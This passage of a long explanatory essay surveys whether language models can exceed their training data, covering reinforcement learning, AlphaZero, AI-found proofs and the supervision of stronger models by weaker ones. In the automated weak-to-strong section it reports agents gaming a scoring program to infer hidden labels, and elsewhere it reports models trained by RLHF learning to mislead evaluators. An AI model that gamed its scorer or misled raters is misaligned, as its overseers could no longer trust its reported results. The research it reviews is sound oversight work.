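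After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, averaged over five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed a problem in 538 cases. The new models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Twenty solutions per round is very little teaching, so most of the practice came from the models' own attempts. Even so, the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the choice of problems. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and built for long reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt and only 16.7% in 256. If the test cut off its answers, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish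 before the cutoff.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved within 256 attempts on all three tests, but lowered it on all three for Llama 3.1. Whether this training appears to widen or narrow what a model can solve therefore depends on which models are tested.

### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between the experiments is whether the model ever succeeds during training. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Qu prepared three small models differently, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each on combinations of two to four operations. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy on new combinations before and after reinforcement learning.

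| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 examples of combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Moving digits only, plus 300 examples of combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

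In the first row, all three models performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 problems that combined them in new ways, even with 64 attempts at each. Only Gemma then learned anything from reinforcement learning. Qu found in Gemma's training records that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

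This probably also explains why Yuan and colleagues saw models learn to combine skills while Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not. Reinforcement learning can reward a combination of skills only if the model sometimes produces one, even if only once in a few thousand attempts. A model that occasionally combines skills and one that never does could look identical on tests of the separate skills, or even on a test of combinations with too few attempts.

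The choice of training problems also matters. Yuan and colleagues, Abdulsalam and colleagues and *Composition-RL* all rewarded models for solving combined problems. The poor results in *OMEGA* and in the single-operation experiments of He and colleagues came from rewarding each skill separately. Practising the parts makes a combination possible, but it does little to teach the model when to switch from one part to the next.

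The choice of test also affects what a study can find. Given thousands of attempts, ProRL's starting model already solved 91% of the mathematics questions that Wu and colleagues used, which left little room for new abilities to appear. That model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it had benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning. The rewriting and circuit experiments were designed to include problems on which the starting model failed. Standard tests are therefore likely to make reinforcement learning look more like sharpening existing abilities, and purpose-built tests to make it look more like creating new ones.

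Longer training may help, since the merged steps in the rewriting experiment appeared only after thousands of rounds, but it is not enough by itself. Wu and colleagues found that on two mathematics tests a model solved more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end. When training begins may matter too. Qu, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to unfinished base models could raise success even at large k, whereas the usual order, with fine-tuning first, mostly sharpened them.

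The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion. A stronger base model should succeed at least occasionally on more kinds of problem, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Results from small models may therefore understate what the same method can do in the largest systems.

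## What systems built on likelihood training have done beyond the human record

Programs trained by reinforcement learning played Go far better than humans before anyone used the method to train large language models to reason. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the moves of strong human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first day of training.

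AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of over 5,000, according to DeepMind (2017). The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated about 3,700, and a player 1,300 points behind can expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand. AlphaGo Zero also developed strategies that departed from human convention.

### How self-play improves a player

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero's network gives every legal move a probability P and estimates the value of the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A search then tries out continuations many times over. At each position it next tries the move with the highest value of

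Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, n is the number of times it has tried the move, N is its total number of tries from the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. One move, which the network gave a probability of 60%, has an average value of 0.50 after 60 tries and scores 0.60. Another move, which the network gave 5%, has an average value of 0.70 after four tries and scores 0.80. The search tries the second move next, and if its average value stays that high, it will end with the most tries and the program will play it.

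*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero, a more general version, learns from these searches. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training lowers

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to that move, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The second term is the cross-entropy loss from likelihood training, so the network still learns by imitation, in this case of its own search.

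Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Copying the search makes the network stronger, which makes the next search stronger. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network could only approach the fixed version of Stockfish it copied, whereas the search that AlphaZero's network copies improves along with the network. The first term ties the process to something outside the network, because the rules of the game decide who won.

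AlphaGo Zero still needed search after training to play at full strength. Its network had a rating of 3055 when it played without looking ahead, more than 2,000 points below the full system.

### From moves to proofs and programs

In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that started from human proofs, uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Given what a proof has established and what remains to be shown, AlphaProof's network proposes next steps. Lean carries out the valid ones and rejects the rest. A search algorithm selects which partial proof to extend, and the network trains on each finished proof, which makes it more likely to propose similar steps. For the hardest Olympiad problems, the system also generated variations of the problem and trained on those before it solved the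 original.

A proof checker such as Lean lets a system keep partial results, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts a proof takes. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Sampling the whole proof at once would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the proof splits into four lemmas of five steps each, every lemma takes 100,000 attempts on average, so all four take 400,000. Choosing lemmas well still depends on what the model has learned, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful.

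AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same approach to programs. A language model receives some of the best programs found so far and proposes changes to them. An automatic test scores each new program, and the good ones go into the pool used for the next prompts. The language model's weights stay fixed, so all the improvement comes from the growing pool. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

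### A hypothesis that many proofs relied on

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they meet every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". There are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than checking them all. More precisely, the time any algorithm needs in the worst case would grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

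*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n, as the square root of n does when it grows tenfold for a hundredfold increase in n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. It produced 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean. Anthropic does not describe how it trained the model.

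The new algorithms have no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This doesn't weaken the refutation, because the hypothesis is about how the running time grows as n increases without limit. Szeider also checked the formal statement that OpenAI verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper.

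Researchers had built many proofs on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a model that repeated the most common view in its training data would have treated it as probably true. Correcting scattered errors in that view could not have refuted the hypothesis. The systems that refuted it had to find an argument that was not in the literature, although they could build it from published ideas. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works.

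### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This is equivalent to the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x never being wrong by much more than the square root of x.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. His own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is the main account of how they worked. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His one detailed example concerns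 a construction called a theta lift, which the proof repeats. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed repeating it about √X times, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

Other AI results came first. In August, Anthropic released a paper on the zeros of the same function, Claude (2026), which names the model as its author. A person posed the problem and guided the investigation. The first round produced 650 ideas, all of which failed, and the second used about 60 copies of the model working together. In October, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and human experts worked through that proof. Alpöge's timeline covers the 41 days from a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

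*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge had not written a conventional paper when he announced the proof, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. Confidence in the proof therefore comes from its formal version, 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

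*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can prove anything in Lean by adding a false assumption.

Proof checkers can have bugs, and a system that searches through millions of attempts could find one more easily than it finds a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that there was a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to. In response to the bugs, he built a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, which the Lean community used on Alpöge's code.

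These theorems show that systems built on likelihood training can exceed the best people in fields where a machine can check the answer. No mathematician had answered these questions, so the systems passed even the super-strong bar, which requires beating the best person on each question. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case because the model worked without human input. A mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together, and it's hard to say how far either would have got alone.

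### How much of the credit belongs to likelihood training

The theorems do not show which part of training was responsible. A direct test would be to run the base model, without reinforcement learning, on the same problem with the same proof checker and computing power. Neither company has published one.

The most relevant public evidence is OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham found that the loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before then and by about 17% a year afterwards. The major theorems followed within months, as one would expect if better base models had made them possible.

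The timing has another possible explanation, though. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is the company catching up and need not continue. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens can't explain a bend in 2026, because that change came with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for it.

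Other evidence favours reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same base-model loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. He suggests that both companies sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

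Two broad indices of capability also did not rise as suddenly as OpenAI's loss fell. In December 2026, METR, where Cotra and Denain work, suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

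Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. He also stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss can therefore show that base models are improving, but not how much each stage of training contributes to what a finished system does.

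There may be no meaningful way to divide the credit between likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it knows a suitable method and carries it out without a mistake, and each has a 20% chance. It then succeeds 4% of the time. If better likelihood training raises the first chance to 80%, the model succeeds 16% of the time, and the same is true if reinforcement learning raises only the second to 80%. With both improvements, it succeeds 64% of the time. Each improvement alone adds 12 percentage points, and the other 36 points of the 60-point gain appear only when the two are combined. This fits Raschka's description, in which the first stage of training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. It also fits the controlled studies of reinforcement learning, where models needed occasional successes before rewards could help.

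### Work without a reliable checker

It is less clear how far these results extend to work that no program can check. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making AI better, but much of what researchers do can't be tested that way.

Finding a proof is different from judging whether one can be found soon. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This is a single answer, and people did poorly too. A week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

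Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would tend to make models better at checkable work than at open-ended work, because it trains them most intensively on work that can be checked. Search would widen the gap, since generating more candidate answers helps only if there is a way to pick out the good ones.

A fairly accurate judge can still be bad at finding rare successes. Suppose a model writes 100 research proposals, one of which is excellent, and a judge approves an excellent proposal 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. About ten ordinary proposals will get through, so choosing at random among the approved ones finds the excellent proposal only 9% of the time. A proof checker that never accepted a bad candidate would raise this to 90%. Writing 1,000 proposals would hardly improve the odds with the first judge, because the number of wrongly approved proposals would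 grow tenfold along with the number of excellent ones.

The same contrast appears within AI-generated mathematics. A proof checker tests whether an argument is correct, but not whether it is short, clear or interesting. The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text of which people understand "some parts". Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof enormously, but its length made it nearly useless as an explanation when it was released. People had also chosen the problems, in Riemann's case more than 160 years earlier. Proving famous conjectures does not test the open-ended work of deciding which questions are worth that much effort.

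Some open-ended work may become easier to check. A proof checker can't verify a proposed experiment, but running the experiment gives a result, as it did for the machine-learning changes that Bansal and colleagues tested. When each test takes months or costs a lot, however, a system gets far fewer corrections than it would from a proof checker like Lean.

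## Drawing out and supervising abilities the supervisors lack

Most work can't be verified with a proof checker, so developers rely on people to mark answers as right or wrong, or to pick the better of two. A model trained to predict these judgments also learns the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a reviewer judges most programs correctly but always misses one kind of security flaw. A model that reports the flaw has a higher loss than one that has learned what this reviewer overlooks.

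Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting, sampling or further training. Supervisors who lack that ability also have to judge whether the elicitation worked, without being able to grade the model's answers.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives an estimate of the best it can do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

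(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student it trained scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, a result the researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. How much of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

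| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
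| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Likelihood training on the chatbot answers first |

The last row is the most worrying, because developers use such predictions as the reward in preference tuning.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed on some wrong answers. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

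The confidence method adds a term to the loss that favours the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 70%, the student leans toward "false", and the two are weighted equally. The student then trains toward a 35% probability of "true", so it keeps its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works only if the student's initial answer is usually better than the label, since it also reinforces the student's mistakes.

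Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be too easy. Language models learn to imitate people, not small models, so a future model may copy human errors much more readily than these students copied their supervisors' errors. The students' training text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, whereas nobody has demonstrated a superhuman ability. In a small experiment that addresses the second concern, an image network whose first stage of training used no labels still did much better than AlexNet, the older network that supervised it.

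### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the effect by how hard it is for a student to copy a mistake without making others. In their example, a crude rule labels a text as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule therefore mislabels a review that calls a film "the cure for a horrible day". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing more. But if the student represents texts by their meaning, this review is close to many other positive reviews, most of which the rule labelled correctly. To copy the mistake, the student would have to mislabel some of those neighbours too.

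A simplified version of their argument assumes that the student always gives neighbouring texts the same label. Let α be the share of texts that the teacher mislabels and u the share of those mistakes that the student copies. Suppose that copying them forces the student to mislabel at least a share cu of the texts that the teacher got right. The student then disagrees with the teacher on at least this share of all texts:

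α(1 − u) + (1 − α)cu = α + u[(1 − α)c − α]

The first term on the left counts the mistakes that the student corrects, and the second counts the right labels that it loses. If (1 − α)c is larger than α, the disagreement is lowest when u is zero. Training only to match the teacher then leads the student to copy none of the teacher's mistakes. If 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, this requires that copying all 20 mistakes would make the student lose more than 20 of the 80 right labels. Lang and colleagues also prove bounds for less consistent students and show how to check the condition on a finite sample.

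The same reasoning explains why a student can do well on texts that the teacher left unlabelled, as long as they have labelled neighbours. The method can fail when the teacher is wrong about an entire subject, because those mistakes have no correctly labelled neighbours and the student can copy them without fitting other labels any worse. Human supervisors probably make many mistakes of this kind, since people who misunderstand a subject tend to be wrong about all the questions that depend on it.

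*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's confidence should match how often it is right, and that the student should not train for too long. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student can also disagree because it has made new mistakes, so a supervisor relying on this result would need a reason besides the disagreement to trust the assumptions.

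Sometimes the supervisor has knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 tasks. The students' accuracy started at 75.1% on average and rose 7.4 points with training on their supervisors' labels, compared with 11.2 points with training on correct labels. The supervisors were 4.1 points above the students' starting level, so the students recovered 46% of the gap between their supervisors' accuracy and the accuracy they reached with correct labels.

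Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly. They attribute this to knowledge the supervisor passed on, though some of these correct answers may be due to chance variation between training runs. Students also gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. A human expert whose knowledge overlaps little with a model's may therefore teach it better than one who knows slightly more but only about the same things.

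### When AI searches for the training method

In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

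One of their methods estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong by comparing the teacher's confidence with the base model's preference under several wordings of the question. It then trained the student on the corrected labels, and recovered 78%.

The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, and they used the scores to guide their search. They also abused the scores by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct label for that question. On a programming task, they ran the programs instead of using the teacher.

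The best method also worked on separate mathematics and programming tasks, so cheating doesn't fully explain its success. But when the researchers applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Their results show that AI can search very effectively for a training method when the right answers are available for scoring. For abilities that nobody can score, developers would have to find a method on other tasks and hope it carries over.

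### Elicitation without any labels

If human labels can teach a model to repeat human errors, developers could try leaving them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the labels with the highest value of

α Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

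Here P is the probability that the base model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ given the other labeled examples, I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose each example claims that one behaviour is more harmless than another. Some compare honesty with lying, and others compare writing correct code with cheating on its tests. Each comparison appears in both directions, and the two cannot both be true. Labels that favour honesty and correct code score well because each makes the other easier to predict. Without the penalty for contradictions, marking every claim "true" could also score well, since the labels would be perfectly predictable.

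ICM starts from a few random labels and changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, the fine-tuned model came within about one percentage point of one trained on correct labels. On judging which chatbot answer was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on crowd workers' labels.

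To test an ability that exceeds people's, the researchers used the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with ICM's labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the annotators' labels. The researchers also trained a chat assistant from the Claude Sonnet 4 base model, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they are stronger evidence that the answers matched what that model rewards than that the answers were good.

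ICM can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

Later work makes the original results look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods, such as using a model's own answers as examples in its next prompt, nearly matched ICM. The original prompts had ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the base model's scores. Without the space, the base model identified the male blogger about 75% of the time with no elicitation, so there was little hidden ability left to draw out. When they ran ICM's published code on the chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and a user without correct labels would not have known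 when to stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM, debate between models and several related methods as ways of finding the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. The model learned that likelihood from human text, in which a popular falsehood can be as coherent as the truth. For example, astrology has consistent rules, and a model can predict one astrologer's claim very well from other astrologers' claims.

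Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, which was picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. In another test, the task was to judge the factual accuracy of statements by politicians and other public figures, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

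Real data causes other problems too. If almost all the programs available for training are harmless, a method may never find the difference between harmless and malicious ones. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no unsupervised method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe example above a random malicious one. A method trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with a smaller one. Many methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

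Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes, not fine-tuning, and they used old models. Their broader warning still applies to newer methods. People most need elicitation without labels when they cannot check the answers, so a failure may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

### Asking for work better than any in the data

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a user could give it text presented as the work of someone better than any author in its training data, such as the title page of a brilliant proof from 2045. But the continuation depends on who is likely to have written such a text, and the likely author changes as the request becomes more ambitious.

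Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that the author of a mathematical text is a powerful AI. If half of all human mathematicians and half of such AIs could have written the proof, the probability stays at 1%. If only one mathematician in a thousand could have written it, but still half of the AIs, the probability becomes

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 83%

The model would then mostly imitate an AI. If it also assigned a high probability to that AI having harmful aims, an accurate imitation would include them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls this simulation risk, and argues that asking for greater ability always increases the risk because the requested output is less likely. The approach can still be worthwhile if the model assigns a probability much less than 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. Now that AI systems have proved famous theorems,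 a model asked for a superhuman proof would naturally predict an AI author, although nothing about a proof suggests that its author is malign.

A more ordinary problem is that false proofs of famous conjectures greatly outnumber true ones, so the most likely continuation of a page that announces such a proof is one that looks convincing but is wrong. Prompting for a superhuman author also takes a model outside its training data, as setting Maia-3's rating to 4000 would.

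When a reliable check exists, users can avoid the hoaxes by keeping only samples that pass. A proof that passes is valid no matter which author the model is imitating. But a program can pass all its tests and still do something harmful that nobody tested for, so the imitated author's aims still matter for programs.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

Preference tuning can take a model beyond its demonstrations, because raters can recognise work better than their own. But it rewards whatever raters approve of. Suppose they accept 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers without a persuasive argument, and 70% of wrong answers with one. If a model is right half the time, learning to argue persuasively raises its approval from 65% to 80% without making it more accurate. If it could instead learn to be right 90% of the time, it would get 85% approval even without persuasive arguments. So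 preference tuning also rewards accuracy when training can improve it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning. The results in the first two rows come from training with different reward models.

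| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The story model learned to invent or select supporting evidence. The reward for programming was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for how the evaluators worked. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' simple tests while still being wrong.

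Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. It cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it did not give the reward model the story at all. When the three researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

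The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference tuning. They do show what can happen when a reward cannot distinguish true answers from plausible ones, and a person judging work they don't understand has the same problem. The comparison is imperfect, because the story model lacked the information to be right, whereas a superhuman model would have it. In the invented example above, such a model would get the most approval by being both right and persuasive, but hiding its remaining mistakes would still increase that approval.

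Developers can also help the raters, for instance by having one model criticise another's work or divide it into smaller pieces. This makes ratings more accurate if the helper does not miss the same mistakes as the model it criticises.

### AI judges that share the model's mistakes

Using AI judges in place of people saves time and can add knowledge that human raters lack. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers. If it answers 80% of questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it, it will give a perfect model 80% and an exact copy of itself 100%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

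Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure of agreement is zero for models that agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers' version uses the full probabilities that models give to each option. Nine models judged other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters judged a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family to be right 71% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Meta model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Alibaba model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

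Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar errors. If that trend continues, AI judges will become less independent as people come to rely on them more.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for correlated voters, ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, ignoring the shared errors made a difference look statistically significant when it was not.

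Switching to another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for grading make correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Some of this correlation could come from unwritten conventions among the human raters whose marks served as the answer key, but the study could not separate the possible causes.

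Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, then accounting for the mistakes the judges share. This works well for ordinary tasks, but for work that no person can assess, the trusted examples have to come from easier problems or from cases where the answer became known later.

### Matching the method to the ability

All these methods assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming. Which method is suitable depends on where the ability came from.

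If a model outperforms its sources because their scattered errors cancel out, sampling at a low temperature or taking a vote among its answers is usually enough to draw out the ability. Training on labels from weak supervisors can also work, because a model is unlikely to learn errors that follow no pattern. Voting doesn't remove popular mistakes, and agreement between judges makes them look more certain. Supervisors can look for such mistakes by testing the model on questions where the popular answer is known to be wrong.

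When only a minority of sources contain the relevant knowledge, the supervisor has to point the model to the right source. A hospital manager can ask for an answer in the style of a specialist journal without being able to write that answer, and a few examples from such journals may work better than a description of the style. Fine-tuning the model on the manager's own opinions would push it toward the wrong source.

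Knowledge that a model has but no source ever stated is harder to draw out, because the model usually answers a direct question with what people believe. Supervisors can compare the probabilities it assigns to different outcomes instead of asking for its opinion, as Luo and colleagues did with neuroscience abstracts. Developers can also fine-tune a model to forecast results that have since become known, then test it on newer ones. The known results provide correct labels that no supervisor had when the questions were first asked, but this works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

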